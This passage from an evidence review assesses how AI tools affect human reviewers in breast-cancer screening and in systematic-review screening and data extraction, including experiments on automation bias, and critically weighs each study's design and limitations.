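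AI-STREAM, a South Korean study published in 2025, comes closest to assisted single review, because one radiologist reads each mammogram in the Korean programme. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. Among the study's 24,543 women, this meant 140 cancers instead of 123. The gain of 0.69 per 1,000 is larger than the 0.44 that a second reader added in the meta-analysis cited by MASAI's researchers. This is encouraging, but the two figures come from different countries and decades, and AI-STREAM included no double reading for comparison.

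ScreenTrustCAD, a non-randomised Swedish study, compared one radiologist plus software with two radiologists on the same women. The radiologist and software found 4% more cancers, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. The software's reading counted separately from the radiologist's, so the result doesn't show how well one radiologist would have done with the final say.

PRAIM, a much larger German study by Eisemann and colleagues, covers 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023. Every woman had two readers. She was counted in the software group if at least one of them used the software, and for more than half of that group only one did. PRAIM therefore measures what the software adds to double reading.

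The radiologists chose whether to use the software for each mammogram, and they could see its "normal" tags before choosing. Some used it to read the mammograms tagged normal, then returned to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because the new viewer lacked features that help with difficult cases. This left too many of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that weighted the data by which readers had seen each mammogram and whether the software had tagged it normal.

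| Per 1,000 women | With the software | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. It may be right, but it treats all the mammograms without a normal tag alike, even though the software rated 3.7% of them highly suspicious in its own group and 3.3% in the comparison group. The software group may therefore still have contained more cancers to find, unless the weighting for readers removed that imbalance. Eisemann and colleagues checked for remaining bias with a placebo analysis, which should show no effect. The difference was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to +11.6%, so bias could still account for much of the gain.

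PRAIM's count of alerts doesn't depend on the adjustment. The software alerted radiologists to 2,233 mammograms that they had passed as normal but it rated highly suspicious, and they changed their minds about 1,077 of them. Doctors then diagnosed 204 cancers among these women. Each woman had another reader who might have caught the same cancer, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far when they write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. Nobody can calculate *a*, the share of correct flags on missed cancers that readers accept, until follow-up shows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were on real cancers.

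After adjustment, 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers found per 1,000 women were in situ cancers, some of which might never have done harm. Some of PRAIM's authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

In GEMINI, the Scottish evaluation by de Vries and colleagues, only one of the 17 workflows was fully live. In that workflow, two people read the mammograms of 10,889 women as usual. The software then flagged 1,345 women whom they had not recalled, and panels of two or three senior readers reviewed their mammograms. The panels recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer. In most of the other cases, they dismissed the flag because the marked feature looked benign or was unchanged from an earlier mammogram, which the software could not take into account. Nearly two-thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less.

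The software may not be the only reason the 11 cancers were found. Four of them had already gone to arbitration during the routine reading and been judged harmless, a mistake that a fresh panel corrected. The researchers had also told the panels to recall women with even subtle changes. A panel with the same instructions but no software might have found some of the 11, though it would have had to read ten thousand mammograms instead of 1,345.

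According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, after the software was introduced into routine screening in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, recalls fell by about a fifth, and reading workload fell by a third. Finding more cancers with fewer recalls is a better result than most of the other studies achieved. But this before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as Gromet's, because anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed.

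### What stored decisions cannot show

Most of the large labour savings reported come from simulations, in which researchers take decisions that readers made without the software and work out what would have happened under a different rule. This is reliable if only the rule changes. But a stored decision to pass a mammogram doesn't show what the reader would have done if a flag had then appeared, so the researchers have to assume a value for *a*. They also have to assume that readers would have examined unflagged mammograms as carefully as before.

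Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. Reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%, and the adjusted gain in detection would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%. The calculation removes the 20 cancers that radiologists in the software group found despite the tag and leaves all other decisions unchanged. But the remaining mammograms would have contained about 16 cancers per 1,000 instead of six, and readers who see cancer more than twice as often may become more suspicious or slower.

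GEMINI's main workflow combines the live panels with a simulated step in which the software replaces the second reader whenever its result and the first reader's are both negative. The first readers whose decisions went into the simulation knew that a colleague would also read every mammogram. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully assess how readers' behaviour would change under the new workflow. The reported reduction of up to 31% in readings assumes that one person reviews each extra flag. With three people, as on some of the live panels, the reduction is 19%.

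Staff of Kheiron, the software's developer, and of DeepHealth, which now owns it, co-wrote GEMINI, but the main analysis was done in a workspace that the company could not enter. Public money funded the evaluation through an NHS award, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026).

The British study by Imperial College London, Google and their partners is the most useful here because the researchers tested one of their simulations with real readers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used stored mammograms and decisions for 115,973 women at five screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. When they replaced the second reader with Google's software, the detection rate rose by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every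 recall and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. Both figures count a cancer as detected if either the reader or the software flagged it, before arbitration.

In the companion study, 22 readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases from two of the services. The table gives the share of cancers that each arrangement would have recalled at the original screen.

| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Two readers, before → after arbitration | Reader and software, before → after arbitration |
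|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 352 | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Between screens | 136 | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| At the next screen | 235 | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| All | 723 | 55.7% → 48.0% | 65.4% → 49.2% |

The reader and software had a simulated advantage of almost ten percentage points before arbitration. Arbitration reduced it to 1.2 points (interval −0.7 to 3.2), which still met the study's five-point non-inferiority margin.

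The two human readers had raised 51 of the cancers that came to light after the original screen, and the arbiters upheld 21 of them (41%). If arbiters treated software as they treat a colleague, they would have upheld the cancers raised by the reader and software at the same rate, or about 51 of 124. They upheld 31, a shortfall that a more careful simulation would not have predicted.

The arbiters often had good reason to overrule the software. Of the 93 women with cancer whom the software recalled and the arbiters did not, 84 had a known tumour location, and in 36 of those cases the software had marked the wrong place. A simulation that counts recalled women treats these cases as successes for the software, although a doctor following the mark would have examined healthy tissue. In another 20 cases, the software had marked the cancer but also other areas. In only 24 cases did the arbiters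 overrule it when it had marked the cancer and nothing else.

The arbiters knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, and only one of them had used such software before, so live arbitration could turn out better or worse. The comparison also favours the human pair in one respect, because the top row contains only cancers that the original screening found, which makes their 100% true by definition. A cancer that only the software could detect counts in the table only if it was diagnosed within 39 months.

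Press coverage describes the research as a study of 175,000 women, the figure in O'Hare's announcement for Imperial. That total seems to include nearly 50,000 women twice, since the numbers of cancers in the arbitration study almost exactly match those for two services in the larger study. Public money funded the work, and Google employees co-wrote both papers.

Kelly and colleagues also ran the software in the background at 12 London sites for about two months, on 9,266 current mammograms. Readers never saw its output, so this part of the study doesn't measure their reactions, but it does show how much the flag rate can differ between stored and current mammograms. The software flagged 6.5% of women for recall on the stored mammograms. At the London sites it began at 11% to 12%, two to three times the rate of the first human readers. The researchers had set its threshold on images from around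 2016, and since then clinics had changed their equipment and readers had changed their habits. After two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the rate fell to 6.7% at one service but only to 10% at the other.

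## Studies of document screening, data extraction and record review

Screening abstracts for a systematic review resembles reading mammograms, because very few of the items are what the reader is looking for and a miss usually goes unnoticed. But a false alarm does much less harm in abstract screening, where it wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time instead of sending a woman for more tests.

Review teams search databases with deliberately broad terms, which can return thousands of records. Reviewers read the titles and abstracts, discard those that plainly don't fit, and then read the remaining papers in full to decide which studies to include. They can correct a wrongly kept abstract at the full-text stage, but nobody looks again at the discarded ones. Most review organisations therefore recommend that two people screen independently. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies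 falsely excluded during literature screening* reports that screening by one person takes about 60% less time.

### What one screener misses

The break-even value of 0.81 for document screening comes from a trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*. They recruited 280 people through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform for volunteers. After a training exercise, each participant received 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic. Participants made 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts, roughly 12 per abstract. Two published reviews served as the reference standard.

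One screener missed 13% of the relevant studies and two missed 3%. Adding the second screener lowered specificity from 79.2% to 68.7%, so out of 1,000 irrelevant abstracts, a pair would keep 313 and a single screener 208. Since about 12 people judged each abstract, the "pairs" were probably combinations of separate decisions. Real pairs may miss slightly more relevant studies, because colleagues who discuss their disagreements can agree to exclude a study that one of them had correctly kept.

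Screeners' training also matters. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a continually updated review, Cochrane Crowd screened 10,198 records and found 109 of the 123 eligible studies, or 89%. The review team attributed the misses to complicated eligibility rules and a training module with only five practice records.

Experienced screeners usually miss fewer studies, but the share they miss varies widely. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* collected four evaluations covering 23 single screenings, excluding evaluations of students and novices. The median share of studies missed was 5%, and the range was 0% to 58%. A second screener is therefore useful partly because the first may miss an unusually large share.

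Nama, Hennawy and colleagues (2021), in *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening*, studied 24 reviews from a children's hospital in Ottawa. In the first ten, 56 of the 325 eligible studies were each rejected by just one of the two screeners. A single screener picked at random would have missed half of these on average, or 8.6% of the eligible studies. The true loss is probably higher, because the list of eligible studies omits any that both screeners rejected.

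Nama and colleagues also found a way to save labour without software. When a screener gave at least two reasons for rejecting a record, relying on that decision alone lost 1.2% of the eligible studies. Relying on one screener lost no eligible studies when the reason was one of five, such as "not human research" or "review article". Rules based on these findings spared the second screener between 10% and 48% of the records and lost less than 2% of the eligible studies on average. A flagging tool should have to outperform this method as well as full double screening.

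*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) is a much larger study. It analysed 139,467 records that 86 reviewers had screened for an American evidence centre. It counted a reviewer's decision as an error if it disagreed with the final list of included studies, and found an overall error rate of 10.76%.

This figure is a poor measure of how many relevant studies reviewers miss. The final reviews included only about 5.5% of the records, so a person who rejected everything unread would have had an error rate of about 5.5%, half that of the real reviewers. Many of the decisions counted as errors were presumably cautious inclusions, which are appropriate when an abstract is unclear. Like the Ottawa figures, the rate leaves out relevant studies that both reviewers rejected.

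Wang and colleagues conclude that software with an error rate similar to people's may be adequate. That follows only if the software also misses no more studies than people do. Two of the five authors worked for Evidence Partners, which sold the screening software DistillerSR.

A later preprint, *Updated Approach to Error Rates in Systematic Review Screening*, applied the same method to other data and reported false exclusions separately. The overall error rate was 3.5%, but the false exclusion rate was 10.9% (interval 4.4% to 17.4%), close to the crowd trial's 13%. Screening with AI assistance had an overall error rate of 1.1%, but the interval reached 9.4%, which is too wide to show that assistance reduces errors.

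### Whether the missed studies change the conclusion

*Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* found only two earlier studies that checked whether missed studies change a review's conclusions. In one, by Shemilt and colleagues, the missed studies changed no conclusions. In the other, by Pham and colleagues, single screening led to substantial changes in three of six screenings. Nama and colleagues quote a figure of 43% of reviews, which may be the same result with a different denominator. Six screenings are too few to estimate how often single screening leads to such changes.

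How much it matters to lose 8.6% of eligible studies must depend on the review. The median review in the Ottawa study had 26, so it would lose about two. That would usually have little effect on an average over 26 similar trials, but it might change the answer to a question that only three of them address.

Nama and colleagues compared 28 eligible studies that their labour-saving rules had lost with 55 that the rules had kept. The lost studies had a median of 303 participants and the kept studies 178, and the two groups had similar citation counts and appeared in similar journals. A sample of 28 could hide a moderate difference, but these results give no sign that screeners miss only unimportant studies.

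### DistillerAI as the second screener

In 2019, Gartlehner, Wagner and colleagues tested whether a machine could replace the second screener (*Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*). Five teams of professional reviewers separately screened the same 2,472 abstracts, looking for 42 trials of depression treatments that a published review had included. Two people in each team screened 300 abstracts to train DistillerAI, a classifier that estimates from an abstract's text how likely it is to be relevant. One person then screened the other 2,172 without seeing the tool's predictions, and a colleague settled disagreements between the person and the tool. The tool's prediction therefore counted as a second screening decision, as in some of the mammography studies.

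| Arrangement | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One person and DistillerAI, with a colleague settling disagreements | 78% (66–90%) | 95% (92–97%) |
| One person alone | 78% (66–89%) | 94% (91–97%) |
| DistillerAI alone | 14% (0–31%) | 98% (97–100%) |

The tool was too weak to help. Even if it had flagged 14% of the studies the person missed, and the colleague had accepted every flag, sensitivity would have risen by only three percentage points (0.22 × 0.14). On average, the person kept about 152 abstracts, the tool kept 43, and they disagreed on 174. In roughly 140 of those disagreements, the person had already kept the abstract, so the colleague's review could remove a false alarm but not recover a missed study.

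The study had no arm with two human screeners, but its results suggest that a second person would have helped much more. Of the 42 trials, 23 were missed by at least one of the five teams. Each team's training set included 10 to 16 of the 42, and the sensitivities exclude these. If each team had a 22% chance of missing any given one of its remaining trials, and the misses were independent, about 24 trials would be missed at least once. With independent misses, a second screener would raise sensitivity to about 95%. The count of 23 is small and noisy, so it is still likely that the teams found some of the same trials hard.

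These results come from one classifier trained on 300 abstracts and are now out of date as an assessment of screening software. *Literature horizon scan for new scientific data on plants, microorganisms and animals* (2026), a report for the European Food Safety Authority, tested a more recent version of the DistillerSR screening software. The team trained it on 4,472 double-screened records, about 15 times as many as the earlier classifier had, and measured a sensitivity above 92% and a specificity of about 94%. Only 122 of those records were relevant, so each round of testing covered about 24 relevant studies.

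### What language models find on their own

Language models don't need such a training set, and they do far better than DistillerAI did. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on nearly 120,000 records from the searches for 23 Cochrane reviews. The best combinations of model and instructions found 76% to 100% of the relevant studies. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reports a similar range, 77% to 100%, for three other models on five reviews.

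The wording of the instructions matters a good deal. Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026) tried 515 prompts on three openly available models in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*. Sensitivity averaged 84%, but specificity was below 40%, so the models also kept most of the irrelevant papers. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

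Measured sensitivity also depends on the reference standard. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o found every study that people eventually included in a regularly updated review. Its sensitivity ranged from 58% to 100% when measured against the abstracts that people had kept at the first stage. The lower figures need not cause concern, because many abstracts that people keep out of caution turn out to be irrelevant.

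These figures are all for a model working alone. The benefit to a human screener depends on *f*, the share of the screener's misses that the model flags. If *f* were 90%, and the screener sent every flagged abstract on to full-text reading, sensitivity would be 0.866 + 0.134 × 0.9 = 98.7%, slightly higher than that of the crowd trial's pairs. If the model tended to miss the same abstracts as the screener, and *f* were only 60%, sensitivity would be 94.6%.

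Screeners can send every flagged abstract on to the full-text stage, because reading the full text will show which ones don't belong. Sciurti and colleagues call this using the model and the person "in parallel".

False flags give the reviewer more to read. Adam and colleagues cite a 2025 test of GPT-4 that found a sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 85.2%. At that specificity, a set of 5,000 mostly irrelevant abstracts would produce up to 740 false flags, and reading 740 papers at ten minutes each would take 123 hours. The DistillerAI study cites an estimate that one person needs 83 to 125 hours to screen 5,000 abstracts, so reading the falsely flagged papers could take up all the time saved by not using a second screener. With a specificity of 94%, there would be at most 300 false flags, or 50 hours of reading.

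### One person working with a model

Studies that combine a person with a language model are much rarer than studies of models alone. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* found 66 combinations, pairing either two models or a model and a person, that missed no relevant studies. But the researchers could identify these combinations only because they already knew which studies were relevant, so a team starting a new review wouldn't know which one to choose.

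Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, repeated a finished review of the costs of pancreatic cancer but replaced one of the two screeners with a trained classifier. A person still screened every abstract, and staff settled disagreements. Of the 89 abstracts the original team had kept, the person and the classifier together missed four. The classifier's sensitivity was 82% to 87%, so it would have missed roughly 12 to 16 on its own.

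The paper attributes those four losses to the tool. But the human screener had seen them too, so either that person or whoever settled the disagreement also rejected them. Staff rejected 192 of the 251 abstracts the tool kept. Losing four of 89 is a good result, but it comes from a single review of 1,359 records.

In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) traced the causes of 108 disagreements between people and language models in six software-engineering reviews. In 59 cases a model had kept a paper that people had rejected, and the researchers attributed only one of these to human error. Most of the others arose because the model misjudged the topic, gave too much weight to a keyword or kept a paper that mentioned the subject only in passing.

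Only one of the 59 flags recovered a genuine miss, but in four of the six reviews several people had already reached a consensus, which left few misses to find. In the other two, a single researcher had made the decisions, and the models kept 24 papers that the researcher had rejected, including the one genuine miss. The same researcher also checked the conflicts and may have missed some of their own mistakes.

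One person screened records for the review *Operative Indications for Lateral Compression Type 1 Pelvic Ring Injuries* with help from ChatGPT. The reviewer checked all 77 abstracts that ChatGPT proposed rejecting and agreed each time. Without an independent second reading, we can't tell whether ChatGPT was right every time or the reviewer deferred to it. ChatGPT had also proposed rejecting 304 records by title, most of which the reviewer didn't check individually. Blind rechecks of a random sample can catch some wrong rejections. In *Mapping Integrative Decision-Making Frameworks in Advanced Cancer Care*, for example, two people rechecked 151 records that software or fixed rules had excluded and restored one.

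The study that comes closest to measuring *f* appears not to have published results by early October 2026. In *Detecting false exclusions in single-reviewer literature screening by using AI tools*, Affengruber, Kleijnen and Gartlehner (2026) plan to test ASReview, Rayyan, EPPI-Reviewer and DistillerSR's current system as second reviewers. They will take single reviewers' stored decisions from two published reviews and count how many of the wrongly rejected studies each tool catches.

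Like the mammography simulations, the study uses stored decisions, so it can't show how reviewers would respond to the flags. Its reference standard is double review, so a tool can at best match the pair. Even so, a well-measured *f* for four widely used tools would be more useful than another dozen sensitivity estimates for models working alone.

### Copying data out of studies

Once a team has chosen its studies, reviewers extract the data by copying details such as patient numbers, doses and results into a table. Anyone checking the table looks for wrong and missing entries. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an error rate of about 30% when one person extracts the data, regardless of experience. That rate counts even small discrepancies, so many of the errors are trivial.

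Many teams have two people extract all the data separately, but little evidence shows how much this helps. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found error rates of up to 50% but only one study that compared extraction methods. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* says that double extraction reduces errors slightly.

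Mathes and colleagues report that errors often influenced the estimated effects of treatments, but according to the hip-replacement case study, the influence on key outcomes was not statistically significant wherever researchers had examined it. These findings can both be right, because an error can shift an estimate without the shift being statistically significant.

*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that the language models it tested were usually right about what they extracted but often omitted key information. Tailoring the instructions to the task raised sensitivity by up to 15%. A later test, *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, found far fewer omissions, with a sensitivity of 96.6% and a positive predictive value of 98.2% over nearly 118,000 data points.

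Omissions are harder for an assisted reviewer to check than entries in the table, because the reviewer can look up the passage an entry came from but has to search the whole paper to check a blank. That search is most of the work the model was supposed to save. In the Claude 3.7 test, extraction took 4.5 minutes per article for the model alone, 64.5 minutes with human checking and about 240 minutes by hand.

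*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of a person and a model together. In six ongoing reviews, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person checked it, while other people extracted the same data without a model. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced which entry then compared the results. According to the preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, the methods agreed on 77% of 9,341 data elements from 63 studies. Omissions were the most common error, and the model saved 41 minutes per study.

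Given how often people make mistakes, agreement of 77% doesn't count against the model. The adjudicators had to judge which version was right in more than 2,000 cases, and the researchers acknowledge that this was partly subjective. The design is still much better than measuring a model against human data and assuming that the people were right. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* (Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues, 2025) and *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* both describe the model as a second reviewer, but they tested the model's own extraction against people's, so neither shows how many human errors the model would have caught.

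*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* randomised the order in which participants worked with and without a model. Accuracy was 100% both ways, but the trial was too small to support the paper's interpretation that the model maintains data quality. Participants extracted only nine items with the model and 11 without it, and nine correct items out of nine are compatible with a true error rate of up to about a third.

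### A model asked to find planted errors

A model can also act as a flagging tool, checking data that a person has extracted. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this role on ten documents about health and urban planning. In the first test, the model received data that a person had extracted correctly. It rated the data accurate and suggested 53 changes, 12 of which a reviewer thought might be useful.

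The researchers then planted 39 errors, including wrong publication dates, swapped columns and text from a different document, and told the model to compare the data carefully with the sources. The model found two of them, or about 5%. With an *f* of 5%, a reviewer who caught 80% of errors unaided would catch 81% with the tool.

The researchers made the task harder for the model by using the review's own protocol as instructions, deliberately without refining it, and by giving the model five documents at once. The model is from 2024, and a current one that checked one entry at a time might do much better. But the planted errors were cruder than most real ones, and a reviewer who didn't know about them would have had no reason to doubt the entries the model didn't flag. Planting errors is also an easy way to measure *f*, and a team could repeat the exercise with the model it plans to use.

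### Reviewing patient records

Hospitals and researchers also pay people to read patient records and enter the relevant facts in a database. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* tested a model on this task with four clinicians. Each reviewed ten patients' records by hand and corrected the model's entries for another ten. The model linked every entry to the passage it came from so the clinician could check it quickly.

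Each clinician worked both with and without assistance, so one person's skill or carelessness affected both sides of the comparison. The title claims gains in both speed and accuracy, but these are relative to one unaided clinician, and four people are too few to represent clinicians in general. Testing whether a model can replace a second reader would have required two clinicians to review the same records independently.

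A model does not always save time, either. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians answered 19 questions about each patient's heart failure, using either the record alone or the record and a model's summary. They took an average of 9.5 minutes with the summary and 10.3 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Physicians who keep going back to the record to check a summary will save little time.

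*Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* reports much larger time savings. Five breast surgeons had spent about 1,025 hours entering data on 1,336 patients by hand, or 46 minutes per patient. Two physicians using a language model processed data on 1,734 other patients in about 96 hours, or just over three minutes per patient. In three minutes, a physician can check some of the model's entries but can hardly reread a patient's record to find what the model left out.

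## Experiments on how reviewers respond to flags

Experiments, most of them with mammograms, show that people can miss targets when they rely on a tool to find everything that matters. A flag may help a reviewer catch a target they would have missed, or cause a false alarm if the item is clean. The absence of a flag can make a reviewer less suspicious of a target they would have caught alone. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's output, including the absence of a flag, when one's own evidence points the other way. *The message matters*, which summarises earlier laboratory work, reports that people miss more cancers when a tool fails to mark them than when they have no tool.

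### Marked and unmarked cancers

Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, tested detection software that is now long obsolete. Nineteen radiologists read 120 film mammograms from Florence. All had passed as negative at screening, but 31 of the women developed cancer within two years. A week or two later, the radiologists read the films again with printouts of the software's marks. The researchers also simulated double reading by combining the unaided decisions of every possible pair of radiologists and acting on either reader's mark.

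| | One reader, unaided | One reader with the software | Two readers, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer readings in which the reader identified the cancer | 32.2% | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| Other readings that led to a recall | 16.9% | 23.9% | 26.1% |

By these figures, the software provides most of the benefit of a second reader, but the researchers counted only the recalls that the software added. If a radiologist suspected a cancer on the first reading and dropped the suspicion when the software did not mark it, the aided reading still counted as a success. The software therefore could not lower anyone's measured sensitivity.

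The radiologists did drop suspicions when the software left a cancer unmarked. It left 16 of the cancers unmarked, which gave 304 readings. Radiologists reported a suspicion in 77 of those readings without the software and in only 31 with it. Subtracting the 46 lost readings from the 58 that the marks added would leave a sensitivity of about 34%, barely above the unaided figure. Ciatto and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that the software is meant only to add recalls. That fairly describes its intended use, but a clinic would have to enforce it, for example by not letting readers withdraw a recall after seeing the marks.

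The same counts give a rough idea of how often readers acted on a mark. They had missed a marked cancer in about 172 readings and changed their minds in 58 of them, about a third. They accepted perhaps one in ten of the marks on clean films they had passed. So they could tell correct marks from false ones to some extent, but they rejected most of the correct ones.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used a test set designed to include many of the tool's failures. Twenty British film readers judged 60 cases with the tool's marks. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the tool had failed on 20 of those. The readers' sensitivity was so low that the researchers had another 19 readers judge the same cases without the tool.

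| What the tool did with the cancer | Cancers | Recalled by readers with the tool | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked it | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Left the mammogram unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Differences between the two groups of readers probably explain some of this gap. The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they couldn't assign readers at random. Readers with the tool recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers too, and raised slightly fewer false alarms, which suggests they were more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance lowered the share of cancers they recalled by nine points in every row, the missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points in the bottom row. Six of the cancers may also have been invisible on the films. Without those six, the figures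 for unmarked cancers are 33% and 54%, so the gap remains.

The magazine Patient Care reported a smaller effect in another study. Among cancers that appeared within a year, sensitivity with the tool hardly changed for those it marked (82.7% to 83.1%) but fell from 37.4% to 30.1% for those it did not mark.

The readers in the 2004 experiment may have had good reason to feel reassured when the tool left a mammogram unmarked. All 20 who used the tool had encountered it in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained one or two unmarked cancers and six to eleven unmarked normal cases. An unmarked mammogram in that trial was therefore less likely than average to show cancer. In the new set, a third of the unmarked mammograms showed cancer, and nobody told the readers that the tool had become less reliable. Four of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards thought that it had missed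 the same proportion of cancers as before.

When no mark appeared, readers may have searched less thoroughly, or they may have seen the abnormality and dismissed it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* gives some evidence for the second explanation. In one experiment, people more often mistook a cancer for a benign mass when the tool had marked the wrong place. The same laboratory did not find this in all its experiments.

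### Which readers gain and which lose

The earlier trial had found no significant average effect of the tool. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed its results, splitting them by the difficulty of each cancer and the skill of each reader. They measured skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one when the reader worked without the tool.

With the tool, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six most skilled found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7). The tool had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the difficult ones.

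The loss among the best readers was measured on about 90 pairs of readings, and a net change in 13 of them would produce it. The researchers also drew the boundary between the groups after looking at the results. Some of the six may have ranked at the top partly through luck in the unaided session, which would not carry over to the aided one. Povyakalo and colleagues consider this unlikely to have mattered much, because skill and unaided sensitivity were only weakly related. The analysis is a good reason to look for such losses in other data, but it doesn't establish that experts in general do worse with a tool.

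Later experiments suggest that inexperienced readers are more easily misled. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings. A purported AI system suggested a grade for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes are in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

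| Experience | Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are very large, but they come from comparing right advice with wrong advice, so part of each drop reflects the help that right advice gave rather than the harm that wrong advice did. Readers may also copy a suggested grade, which covers the whole case, more readily than they accept a mark on an image. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the system was simulated, so the experiment shows how radiologists treat what they believe to be AI advice.

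*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect of experience. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, with and without commercial software. With the software, the three inexperienced readers raised their sensitivity from 69% to 100%, correcting all 11 of their misses. But when the software flagged a healthy vessel, they rated it "certainly not" an aneurysm in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the flag. The three very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in each condition.

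This is the most favourable result for flags in any of these experiments, and the choice of scans helps explain it. The researchers selected scans in which the software had found a real aneurysm or raised a false flag. They did not set out to include aneurysms it had missed, so the experiment could reveal little about the harm of a missing flag. Many of the readers said they weren't much concerned about such misses, because they assumed the makers had tuned the software for high sensitivity. Readers were also about a quarter faster with the software.

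### The same question with current software

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on missed cancers with current commercial software. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again six weeks later with the software's marks. For the 14 cancers that the software had missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the marks, so the problem that Alberdi and colleagues described persisted despite twenty years of improvements in the software.

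When unaided, the readers recalled most of 14 healthy women whom the software wrongly flagged. They recalled fewer of them after seeing the false flags, the opposite of the expected effect, and specificity on these women rose from 21% to 39%.

So the readers recalled fewer people in both groups, and the unaided round always came first. They may have been more cautious about recalls in the second round. If that explains the 18-point fall among the healthy women, it could explain up to 18 of the 32 points lost on the missed cancers. Eye-tracking gives some evidence against a general change, since Taib's team told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that readers' visual search changed only where the software was wrong. But the changes were small. On missed cancers, readers fixated 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, which seems too small a difference to explain why sensitivity nearly halved. Perhaps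 they saw many of the cancers and dismissed them.

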